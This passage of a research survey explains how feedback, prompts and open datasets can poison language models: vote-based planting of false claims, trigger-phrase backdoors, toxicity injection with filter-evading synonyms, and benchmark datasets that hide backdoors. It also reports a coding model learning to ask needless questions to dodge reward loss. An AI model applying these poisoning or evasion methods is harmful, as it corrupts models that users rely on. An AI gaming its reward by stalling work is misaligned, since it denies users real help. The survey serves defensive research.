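Here f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original probability. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the new model and the original. The function σ is the same as in the reward model's loss, and the researchers set β to 0.1.

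Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so every vote has a loss of 0.5. If an attacker approves a false answer and training makes it ten times as probable while z₀ stays close to zero, the loss falls to 0.44. At 1,000 times the original probability, the loss is 0.33, but because β is so low, its slope is still 89% of its initial value, and later votes for the same claim affect training almost as strongly as the first.

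*Step-KTO* (2025) describes the original KTO loss, which also has separate weights for approvals and disapprovals. A provider could lower the weight on approvals to weaken an attacker's upvotes, but the attacker could downvote the true answer instead.

### Getting the model to write the false answer

To get the model to produce false answers that an attacker could approve, Hilel and colleagues told it to flip a coin and answer according to the result. In one prompt, the model was to reply on heads that a "wag", an invented animal, comes from the African jungle and likes apples, and on tails that the wag is not a recognised species. The attacker gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

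An attacker's feedback has more effect when the model is equally likely to give a true or a false answer. Suppose the model chooses between the two and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can approve the false answer only when the model gives it, which happens in a share p of attempts. In a simplified account of training, each approval shifts the model's preference in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already certain can't become more probable. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so an attempt is about 25 times as effective at 50%.

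Zephyr gave the false answer in 68% of attempts, sometimes with extra text around it. Qwen 2.5, an open model of similar size, gave it in 47%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it in 43% of 150 attempts. The GPT-5 result shows that a much stronger model will follow such a prompt, but Hilel and colleagues did not train GPT-5, so they did not test whether votes can change it.

The attacker also needs the model to repeat the claim when nobody mentions a coin. In a second version of the attack, the researchers ended the prompt with the ordinary question "What is a Wag?" so that the model would connect the approved answer with that question.

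### What 200 poisoned votes did

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset of rated answers and represented honest users' votes. The researchers then tested the model with multiple-choice questions, in which one option contained the planted claim, and with open-ended questions. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers.

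| Attack | Training method | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, attacker writes the answers | KTO | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, coin flip | KTO | 5% | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal, coin flip and question | KTO | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
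| Insecure code | KTO | Not given | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

When the attacker could write the answers, the model learned the false claim almost perfectly. Ordinary users can't write the answers, but the experiment shows that preference tuning can change what a model states as fact. The model's score on a short test of general ability fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a provider that checked only general ability would not have noticed the change.

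The 2025 preprint gave the starting rate as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, while the ICLR version uses 5% throughout. The rise is large from either starting rate.

More importantly, a model choosing at random between two answers would pick the false one half the time. The plain coin-flip attack brought the rate to 51%, so it removed the model's strong preference for the true answer without clearly creating a preference for the false one. Adding the question raised the rate to 65%, which is better evidence that the model had come to favour the planted claim.

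### Adding more honest votes

Hilel and colleagues used false financial news, including a 9% fall in the S&P 500, to test whether honest votes dilute an attack. They varied the number of poisoned votes from 10 to 1,000 and added up to 10,000 honest ones. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned votes. With that many poisoned votes and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

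The researchers concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of all votes. They suggest that votes on unrelated subjects do little to cancel votes that all promote the same claim. If that is right, having a huge number of users protects a chatbot less than providers assumed.

However, the ordinary votes in this test came from a general dataset, so few if any would have concerned the planted headlines. Honest votes on the same claim should offset dishonest ones, because near the start of KTO training, a thumbs down on an answer pushes the model about as hard as a thumbs up, in the opposite direction. If 100 dishonest votes approved the false headline and 60 honest votes rejected it, the attack would have the effect of about 40 unopposed votes.

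Honest users can reject the headline only if they see it, which would rarely happen before the attack had worked. Once the provider released the poisoned model, many people would ask about the S&P 500 and their votes could help correct the next version, but very few would ask about wags. An attacker who chooses an obscure subject therefore has a lasting advantage, as an advertiser does with rare searches in autocomplete.

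Hilel and colleagues attribute the 34% starting rate to small models' tendency to invent facts about finance, and argue that this rate makes their results conservative. The second claim is doubtful, because a model that already chooses the false headline a third of the time needs to change less. The size of the final effect is also slightly uncertain, because the paper reports 80.7% for the main experiment but their conference poster gives 86.7% for fake news.

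### Answers to open-ended questions

Most people ask a chatbot open questions rather than giving it two answers to choose from. When the researchers tested the model with open questions, the coin-flip attack usually failed to plant facts. They tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. Even 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000 did not make the model state the false claims about animals or finance.

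The researchers got a result only when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned. The planted claim then appeared in 16% of the open-ended answers. They call this experiment preliminary. The poster reports lower rates for large volumes of data, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news.

Hilel and colleagues think that more poisoned votes would close the gap between the two kinds of test. The form of the training prompts may also explain the gap. A coin-flip prompt contains two sentences and the model is rewarded for choosing one, so the task resembles a multiple-choice question. The model could learn to choose the sentence about the African jungle without learning to produce it unprompted. The attacker-written answers followed plain questions, so they did not have this limitation, and they worked in 93% of open-ended tests with only 200 examples.

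Insecure code was the exception. The attacker approved programs containing the setting verify=False, which turns off a check that a web server is genuine and lets someone intercept the connection. The trained model included the setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

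This is their most worrying result, because programmers often copy code without checking every setting. But the ICLR version gives no starting rate for insecure code, so it is unclear how much of the 60% came from the attack. The multiple-choice result of 53% is even harder to interpret. The main text describes two options per question, which would make 53% close to chance, but the appendix describes three. The poisoned share of the examples also differs between versions of the paper, from 40% (800 of 2,000) in the preprint to 10% (200) in the ICLR version.

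The published training and test examples also ask for data from the same web address. Hilel and colleagues do not report whether the model began turning off the check for other addresses.

### The same attack with DPO

The ICLR version adds a test with DPO to see whether the weakness is specific to KTO. The researchers reused the prompts and answers about the invented animal and poisoned 10% of 2,000 preference pairs. The model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5% of open-ended answers.

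Hilel and colleagues write in their ICLR abstract that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization". That is a generous description of the DPO result, a rate of 11%, when the same attack reached 51% or 65% with KTO. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase from the starting rate, but the effect is much weaker than with KTO either way. This test gives little reason to fear the coin-flip attack on a DPO-trained model, but a provider could not rely on DPO for protection, since other attacks on it have worked well with few examples.

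### Whether a single user could do it

The abstract also claims that "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes for everyone. One person could produce enough votes for the smaller experiments. At GPT-5's false-answer rate of 43%, a user would need about 233 attempts to get 100 false answers to approve, which would take about two hours at 30 seconds per attempt.

It is much less certain that a provider would use all those votes. If it trained on a random 1% of the votes it collected, the attacker would have to cast 10,000 to get about 100 into the dataset. The provider might also use votes less directly. In the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, for example, users' votes were one of several reward signals. Hilel and colleagues trained the model on the votes themselves, which gives an attacker more direct influence over it.

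According to the appendix, a script combined prompts with answers from prepared files and assigned the votes automatically, so the experiments involved no real accounts or live service. This shortcut is reasonable because the researchers separately checked that models would produce the false answers when asked, but real answers from Zephyr would have contained more stray text.

Hilel and colleagues also tested the model straight after training, without another round of tuning on clean data, which a provider might do before its next release. In the experiments by Sanderson's team, later training on clean preference pairs removed some backdoors almost completely. A false claim planted through votes might fade in the same way.

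The researchers acknowledge that they mainly studied KTO, used a narrow set of examples, and worked with open models because they could not examine the safeguards in commercial systems. They describe their aim as exposing a weakness in this kind of training, and say they have contacted major providers. Their evidence shows that a few hundred votes can influence a 7-billion-parameter model that learns from them directly, but it does not show that one person has changed, or could change, a large commercial chatbot.

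### Poisoning a model with prompts alone

Someone who never clicks a feedback button may still influence training, because developers reuse people's prompts in the second stage of RLHF. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who controls only some of the prompts and wants the model to write toxic text whenever someone mentions a particular politician.

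The attack exploits mistakes that the reward model already makes. Chen and colleagues found suitable prompts in two ways:

- They gave many sentences to GPT-2, an old public model, with and without the politician's name. They kept those that led to toxic answers only with the name, provided that a substitute reward model still scored the answers highly.
- They took toxic sentences that had fooled the substitute reward model, put them in prompts with the name, and had a program search for a string of extra characters that would make a model repeat the sentence.

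If the target model responds in the same way during training, it receives a high reward for toxic text and learns to produce more of it when the name appears. Unlike the annotators in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker does not have to falsify any judgements.

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on data containing different shares of these prompts. They then had another program score the toxicity of its answers. The table gives the average scores for test prompts that included the name:

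| Poisoned prompts | Selected sentences | Sentences with extra characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.168 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.203 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.204 | 0.217 |

With 1% of prompts poisoned, the second method gave a score of 0.254 with the name and 0.078 without it, which Chen and colleagues report as an increase of 226.9%. This is their strongest result, but oddly, poisoning five times as many prompts had a smaller effect. The table gives no margins of error, so the result at 1% could partly be luck. It also compares the poisoned models with the original Llama 2 rather than with a model given the same training on clean prompts.

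Tests on smaller models included that comparison, with uneven results. On a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on everyday dialogues, the average score with the name was 0.056 after clean training and 0.252 after the stronger attack. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same dialogues, the average score was 0.199 after the stronger attack but 0.256 when randomly chosen sentences with the name added were used instead, so the careful choice of prompts made the attack weaker in that case.

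Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten people could supply 1% of the prompts. They base this on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose users contributed an average of 37.56 prompts each. One percent of a dataset of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts is 40 to 200 prompts, so at that rate two to six people would be enough.

This assumes the developer uses everything the attackers send. A developer with far more prompts than it needs would take a sample. If it chose 20,000 prompts at random from 20 million, the attackers would have to send about 200,000 to make up 1% of the sample. At 37.56 prompts each, that would take more than 5,300 people.

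The attack also depends on the reward model making mistakes that help the attacker. The reward models in these tests were public programs for detecting hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment. Chen and colleagues accept that a better reward model would weaken the attack. They add that newer models such as ChatGPT may refuse many of the prompts, so an attacker would need to collect much more data to find prompts that work.

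### Defences

Hilel and colleagues call for better auditing and cleaning of feedback data, but they did not test any defences. Their experiments still suggest where a provider could intervene.

The simplest measure is to limit the number of votes per account. The provider would lose little by setting a stricter limit for votes on a single subject, because an enthusiastic honest user might rate 50 answers in a month but would rarely approve the same claim about a wag more than two or three times. If each account could cast only two votes on one claim, an attacker who needed 100 votes would have to control 50 accounts.

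The provider could also discard votes on prompts that dictate the answer. In the published examples about animals and finance, the approved sentence appears word for word in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing the prompt with the answer. This filter would also remove some honest votes, such as those from people who asked the model to correct a paragraph and got most of it back unchanged. The provider could keep those votes for training the model to edit text and exclude them only when the answer makes a factual claim.

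The insecure-code attack would be harder to catch this way, because its prompt supplies only the setting and the model writes the rest of the program. A stricter check would remove the coin-flip instruction, give the model the plain request, and ignore the vote if the model no longer wrote similar code. Attackers could then use plain requests and wait for the model to make the mistake on its own. If it did so once in 20 attempts, they would need about 2,000 attempts to get 100 votes, which would be easier for the provider to notice.

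Comparing votes across users helps with subjects that many people ask about. Before training on an unusual claim, a provider could require approval from several accounts with no apparent connection, or show the answer to paid reviewers without the prompt that produced it. A reviewer who saw only "The S&P 500 fell 9% today" could check whether it was true. Requiring agreement could exclude a valid correction about a small village, since nobody else might ever vote on it. Reviewers could check such corrections only if there were few enough of them.

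To defend against attacks through prompts, Chen and colleagues suggest checking high-scoring answers with several reward models and excluding any answer that at least one model rates as harmful. An attacker would then have to find text that none of the models flags. The researchers expect attackers to adapt. The check also would not stop the false claims in Hilel's experiments, because they contain nothing toxic.

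A provider can also take the questions from the conversations whose votes it used to train the new model, remove any instructions about how to answer, and compare the old and new models' replies. A general test is unlikely to include a question about wags, but this one would because the attacker had asked one in those conversations.

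## Experiments with chatbots that keep learning from conversation

A provider that releases a new model every few months has time to compare it with the old one before the public uses it. When a system learns continually, its operator has much less time for this check, and an attacker can see sooner whether a false contribution has worked. Some systems update after every message, while others collect conversations for days or months and then retrain.

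### How one false vote changes an online learner

Suppose a chatbot keeps a number, w, for a particular joke, and estimates the chance that a user will like the joke as σ(w). After each vote, the program makes this change, called a gradient step:

new w = w + η × (vote − σ(w))

The vote is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The developer chooses η, the step size.

If w is 2, the estimated chance of approval is 88%. With a step size of 0.1, one false disapproval lowers the estimate to 87%, and an attacker needs 29 in a row to bring it below 50%. With a step size of 1, one false disapproval lowers it to 75%, and three bring it below 50%. A large step size makes the system respond just as quickly to an attacker's false votes as to honest criticism.

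The developer can reduce each vote's influence by averaging many votes before every update. In a batch of 1,000, one false vote changes w by less than 0.001, even with a step size of 1.

Frequent updates also give an attacker more chances to experiment. If a system updates every five hours, an attacker could try ten attacks one after another in about 50 hours. With five releases a year, the same ten trials would take two years.

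### Attacks planned around the order of the data

The order of the votes also affects the estimate. If w again starts at 2 with a step size of 1, three false disapprovals followed by one honest approval leave the estimate at 58%. If the honest approval comes first, the estimate ends at 46%. An attacker who knows when the system will be in heavy use can therefore have more effect by voting just beforehand.

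*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who can alter a small share of a stream of training data. The attacker may want the model to be as inaccurate as possible when training ends (the semi-online setting), or to make mistakes throughout, because people are using it while it learns (the fully online setting). The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) explains both settings for a simple linear classifier whose workings the attacker knows. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, attacks that took the order of the data into account did more harm than one that ignored it. Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks, the kind of model behind modern chatbots, to later research.

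*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) shows that an attacker can do well without knowing what data will come next or how it is generated. The attacker sees each training example as it arrives and may change it. In one of the paper's methods, model predictive control, the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. The resulting attacks were close to the best possible in the paper's experiments. An ordinary contributor has less control than this attacker because they can't change other people's examples.

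In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when four standard defences would and would not prevent rapid poisoning by a powerful attacker. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, how well the defences worked depended on how easy the task was to learn. False examples are easier to filter out when honest ones fall into clearly separate groups, because the false ones are then more likely to look out of place.

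### Teaching a chatbot to insult people

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested periodic retraining on logged conversations. In their set-up, the developer trains the chatbot to imitate users' messages but not its own replies, to avoid reinforcing its mistakes. Each user message becomes the target response to the three turns before it. The attacker therefore writes the text that the chatbot learns to produce, which someone with only a feedback button cannot do directly.

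The researchers attacked two small chatbots, DD-BART and a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. They built DD-BART, which has 140 million parameters, by training a public language model on dialogues from websites for learners of English. Other chatbots played the honest users, because experiments with people would have been expensive and raised ethical concerns. Each attacked chatbot had 24,000 conversations of ten turns.

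A malicious program joined a chosen share of the conversations, which the researchers call the injection rate, and wrote something abusive at every turn available to it. It took its insults from abusive tweets, from a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, or from a general language model instructed to be rude. The Reddit-trained chatbot was the most effective in most tests, probably because its insults fitted the conversation. The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies after that attack:

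| Injection rate | DD-BART, polite messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

The true rates were probably higher, because the program that counted toxic replies had missed about a third of the toxic messages in an earlier test.

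Poisoning 1% of conversations mainly made the chatbots reply abusively to abusive messages, and had little effect on people who wrote politely. This would matter less in a private chat than on a public forum, where one abusive user could provoke replies that everyone sees.

The researchers also planted a backdoor triggered by uncommon words such as "manifesto". The malicious program put the trigger in a harmless message, waited for a reply, and then wrote an insult. DD-BART gave toxic replies to 0.1% of messages containing the trigger at a 1% injection rate, 49% at 5% and 75% at 10%. At 30%, it gave toxic replies to 90% of messages with the trigger and 3.3% of those without it.

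The same attack never got BlenderBot above about 8%. A second, more repetitive source of insults brought it to 71% at a 10% injection rate and 99.5% at 30%. However, an operator could also spot the repeated phrases more easily. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better because its original training emphasised empathy and other desirable traits. It was also nearly three times as large as DD-BART, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

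### Filters and disguised insults

Weeks and colleagues tested several defences at the 30% injection rate. They then had the attacker disguise each insult by swapping words for synonyms until a public toxicity detector no longer recognised it. The attacker didn't need access to the developer's own filter. These are DD-BART's rates of toxic replies:

| Defence | Toxic messages, plain attack | Toxic messages, disguised attack | Trigger, plain attack | Trigger, disguised attack |
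|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| Researchers' filter on training data | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.02% | 46.6% |
| Perspective, a public moderation tool, on training data | 10.9% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% |
| Researchers' filter on training data and replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Labelling examples as toxic or clean, then requesting clean replies | 6.6% | 33.5% | 0% | 47.5% |

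All the defences worked well against undisguised insults, especially in the backdoor attack, where a filter can break the link between the trigger and abuse without catching every poisoned example. Filtering both the training data and the replies was the best defence overall, but it still let through a lot of toxicity when the attacker used synonyms.

The filters worked much better against the disguised backdoor attack on BlenderBot, keeping toxic replies to the trigger below 4%. Only 16.5% of the disguised insults got past the researchers' filter in that test, so a more careful attacker might have succeeded.

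The plain results also favoured the developer, because the researchers had trained their filter on similar kinds of abuse. When they trained one only on insults, the share of toxic examples it caught fell from 97% to 70% in the DD-BART data and from 96% to 60% in the BlenderBot data. Later experiments in *Optimus* (2025) covered three chatbots and more specialised kinds of toxicity, including agreement with a user's abusive remark. A filter that checks each reply without the message before it could easily miss such agreement, since "Yes, exactly" is harmless after most messages.

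Weeks and colleagues counted poisoned conversations but did not model the accounts behind them, so their results don't show how many accounts an attacker would need, or whether an operator could have excluded the malicious program based on its behaviour across conversations.

### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened a much larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it as learning continually, but say that Meta trains it in successive large batches and does not update it during conversations. One user's message therefore couldn't immediately change the model for everyone, which is what many people believe happened with Tay. If a safety program flagged a user's message or the chatbot's planned reply, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject.

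In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks, all from users who had agreed to share them. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. They put the adversarial share at about 30%, though their detailed figures are 26% of conversations and 29% of users' messages.

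Xu and colleagues call this a share of participants, but they classified conversations. One person could have started many of the adversarial ones, so the proportion of hostile people is unknown. The share is close to the highest injection rate in the table for Weeks's experiment, although BlenderBot 3's users were less consistently abusive. Paid reviewers judged 23% of users' messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others.

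The votes were more reliable than the messages. In adversarial conversations, reviewers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those with no vote. In standard conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore still slightly informative, and Xu and colleagues think much of this feedback was genuine.

They then trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version on the data in several ways. A reward model scored 83.3% of the original version's replies as good. Adding all the users' messages to the training data lowered this to 79.0%, even though there was no known organised attack. Adding the chatbot's past replies, using the reward model to choose which to encourage and which to discourage, raised it to 90.4%. This reward model had been trained on ratings from paid reviewers and existing safety datasets as well as users' votes.

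The chatbot's replies improved overall, but in the most adversarial test conversations the share of safe replies fell slightly, from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers raised that share to 99.6% by adding examples in which the chatbot answered unsafe messages by changing the subject, along with examples that discouraged it from changing the subject in harmless conversations.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

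Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had developed the method that Meta used to filter BlenderBot 3's votes. It relies on trolls being repeat offenders. They tested several versions on simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. The most successful one generally worked as follows:

- Divide the labelled messages into groups. For each group, train a model on the others and have it predict the labels.
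- Discard everything from a user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
- For the remaining users, discard only the labels that disagree.

For example, with a limit of 50%, a user who disagreed on seven of ten labels would lose all ten, while one who disagreed on two would lose only those two.

The researchers trained a small model on 200 messages at a time, about ten from each user, and made half the users trolls. The table gives the model's error rate on clean test messages:

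| Trolls' behaviour | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Mark everything as safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Taking the user's other labels into account usually helped a lot. In the second case, even removing every false label by hand would have left an error of 8%, because the model would have had less data. But the filter was fairly indiscriminate. In that case it caught 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the examples it removed were correctly labelled.

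None of the methods improved on ordinary training when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe, which a deliberate attacker could choose to do. Ju and colleagues suspect the methods failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

For BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues removed the votes of users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions. Reward models trained only on users' votes then judged replies correctly 82.0% of the time, up from 80.7%. Models trained instead on labels from paid reviewers were correct 88.8% of the time, with a quarter as many labels.

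Filtering by user requires several votes from each account. If an attacker casts one vote from each of many fake (Sybil) accounts, the filter has no voting history to examine. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training. If false votes influenced one round, the resulting model might reject honest votes in the next.

### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Cursor now retrains on users' behaviour far more often than Meta did. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward for its code-suggestion model, Tab. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

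0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion when it predicts that at least 25% of people would accept it. According to Jain, the model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

An attacker could exploit that threshold. If 90 honest programmers saw a piece of insecure code and 18 accepted it, the acceptance rate would be 20%. Seven attackers who each accepted it once would raise the rate to just under 26%, and the model would learn to keep suggesting it. If 900 honest programmers saw the code and accepted it at the same rate, the attackers would need 61 acceptances. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account. The attack also requires the model to produce the insecure code in the first place.

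*RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition alongside Cursor as an early adopter of learning from accepted suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this method. Its plug-in reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if they make other edits or do nothing for ten seconds. The system learns from these reports without a separate reward model. Since the plug-in runs on the user's computer, an attacker might alter it to report acceptances that never happened. The operator could check that it had sent each suggestion, but not whether anyone had read it.

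The protections Cursor describes mainly address accidental faults. Its engineers use large batches, test each new version of Composer before release, and monitor how the model behaves in use. They noticed that Composer had begun asking unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. They changed the reward before the model stopped editing almost entirely. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss malicious users, limits on how much one account can contribute, or checks for coordinated behaviour. Cursor may have such protections without publishing them.

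Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. This could make the model more useful to a company with unusual code, but it would leave fewer honest users whose reactions could outweigh an attacker's. In a company with 50 programmers, one dishonest employee would be 2% of the contributors.

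## Contributions to open datasets and public votes

Volunteers build some training datasets in public and check most of the material themselves. This gives honest reviewers a chance to catch poisoned data before anyone trains on it. But anyone can become a reviewer, so an attacker can submit material from one account and approve it from others.

### How volunteers check one another's work

OpenAssistant was a project to collect conversations for training open chatbots. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers took part and that the dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The project split the work into small steps:

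- A volunteer wrote an opening prompt.
- Several others labelled it, and the site dropped it if they found it to be spam or unsuitable.
- Volunteers wrote replies, sometimes as the assistant and sometimes as the user, and others labelled those too.
- Volunteers ranked competing answers, and a program merged their rankings into one.

An attacker could therefore write the answers a model would learn from, but controlling a whole conversation was harder. The site used a lottery to choose which opening prompts to continue, and 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations still had no reply when the dataset came out. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 20 prompts continued would have needed to submit about 93.

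Moderators used a "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. They could also delete everything a user had posted. These tools work well against people who post obvious rubbish. But the site awarded points for answers that others liked, so someone who wrote 95 good answers and five subtly false ones would probably rank high on the ordinary leaderboard instead.

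Kilcher and colleagues checked the moderation with a program that detects toxic language. Deleted messages scored higher than retained ones in every category, but their average scores were still low, so the researchers concluded that such a program isn't enough to decide what to remove.

The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. The average is misleading because a small number of "power users" contributed a large part of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues mention this as a source of bias, but it also matters for poisoning. An attacker who contributed a great deal would have looked like an enthusiast, and a strict cap on each account would have excluded much of the honest data.

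Mozilla's Common Voice has a simpler review, in which two approving votes can be enough to accept a clip. Two down-votes reject a clip that has not already passed, according to the project's founding paper, *Common Voice* (2019), so the first two accounts to vote can accept or reject a clip between them. Volunteers can also supply the sentences to be read aloud, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), so one person with several accounts could take part in every stage.

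Many recordings never get that far. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports 231,120 clips from 19,817 contributors, about 12 each, and only 14% of the hours had been through validation. The backlog later grew. These figures for version 17 of the collection come from *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025):

| Language | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Share validated |
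|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1,273 | 54 | 4% |
| Spanish | 2,219 | 562 | 25% |
| French | 1,147 | 1,013 | 88% |
| Belarusian | 1,765 | 1,717 | 97% |

A developer who trained only on validated clips would have to give up 96% of the Bengali speech, and so would be tempted to use the unvalidated clips too. An attacker could then get clips into the training data without having to get them past a reviewer.

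### Poisoned examples in an instruction collection

Super-NaturalInstructions is an academic collection of tasks, each with written instructions and worked examples, and its organisers encourage anyone to submit more tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a contributor could do to a model trained on such a collection.

The researchers trained versions of T5, an open language model, on ten tasks. Half involved judging whether a text was favourable and half whether it was abusive. The trigger phrase was "James Bond". They spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, across five of the tasks. Each example was a negative text that mentioned Bond and was labelled as positive.

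They then tested the model on 13 tasks that it had not seen in training. The version with 3 billion parameters gave a positive label to 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The attack also worked with other phrases, including "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise.

A reviewer could spot a hostile text with a positive label, so Wan and colleagues also tried examples whose labels were correct. They gave each candidate a score:

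score = number of times the phrase appears − probability that the text is positive

The program rescales both quantities to between 0 and 1. It gives the highest scores to positive texts that repeat the phrase but that a model would mistake for negative. These texts have the most effect in training, because the model has to change its output to classify them correctly. A hundred such examples produced wrong answers 55.6% of the time, and 400 raised this to 77.6%. Such examples are more realistic for a collection with reviewers, although the experiment had no reviewers.

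In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the model useless for any task whenever the phrase appeared. They used 756 training tasks and made the trigger phrase the answer to each poisoned example. Poisoned models often replied to the phrase with a single character. Spreading the examples over more tasks mattered more than adding more examples. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, performance on unfamiliar tasks fell by 10.6 points when the phrase appeared, compared with 8.1 for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, it fell by 43 to 46 points. Limiting how many tasks one person can add examples to would therefore weaken this attack considerably.

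Larger models were easier to poison in the first experiment. With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, resisted poisoning better than the smallest, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally easier to poison.

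Wan and colleagues tested three defences against the mislabelled examples:

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes through the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Train with a tenth of the usual step size | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The first defence relies on false labels being harder for the model to learn, and it caught half of them. But it has to measure the loss at the right point in training. After six passes through the training data, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset.

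### Datasets that developers adopt for a better score

An attacker who publishes their own dataset doesn't need to get past another project's reviewers, but must persuade someone to use it. Developers often choose training data that improves a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* whether one dataset could both raise that score and plant a backdoor.

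They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, for three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, TweetEval tests whether a model can judge the tone of a tweet, and FalseReject tests whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker controls only the training data. The table gives results for Qwen first and Gemma second:

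| Benchmark | Trigger and effect | Poisoned share | Gain in score, points | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Changed option labels; model picks the first option | 5% | 2.3 / 3.6 | 95.8% / 100% |
| TweetEval | Text about AI; model calls it negative | 10% | 17.4 / 20.6 | 99.7% / 100% |
| FalseReject | Questions about self-harm prevention or drug safety; model refuses | 2% | 37.3 / 36.4 | 91.7% / 99.7% |

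In other versions, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test questions, and the developer trains on them to get a better score. Some developers first have another model rewrite the questions and delete any that remain too similar to the originals. This process removed rare words used as triggers, but a trigger based on the subject of the text survived because it was part of the meaning. In all 30 combinations of benchmark, model and scenario, the score rose and the attack succeeded at least 82.3% of the time.

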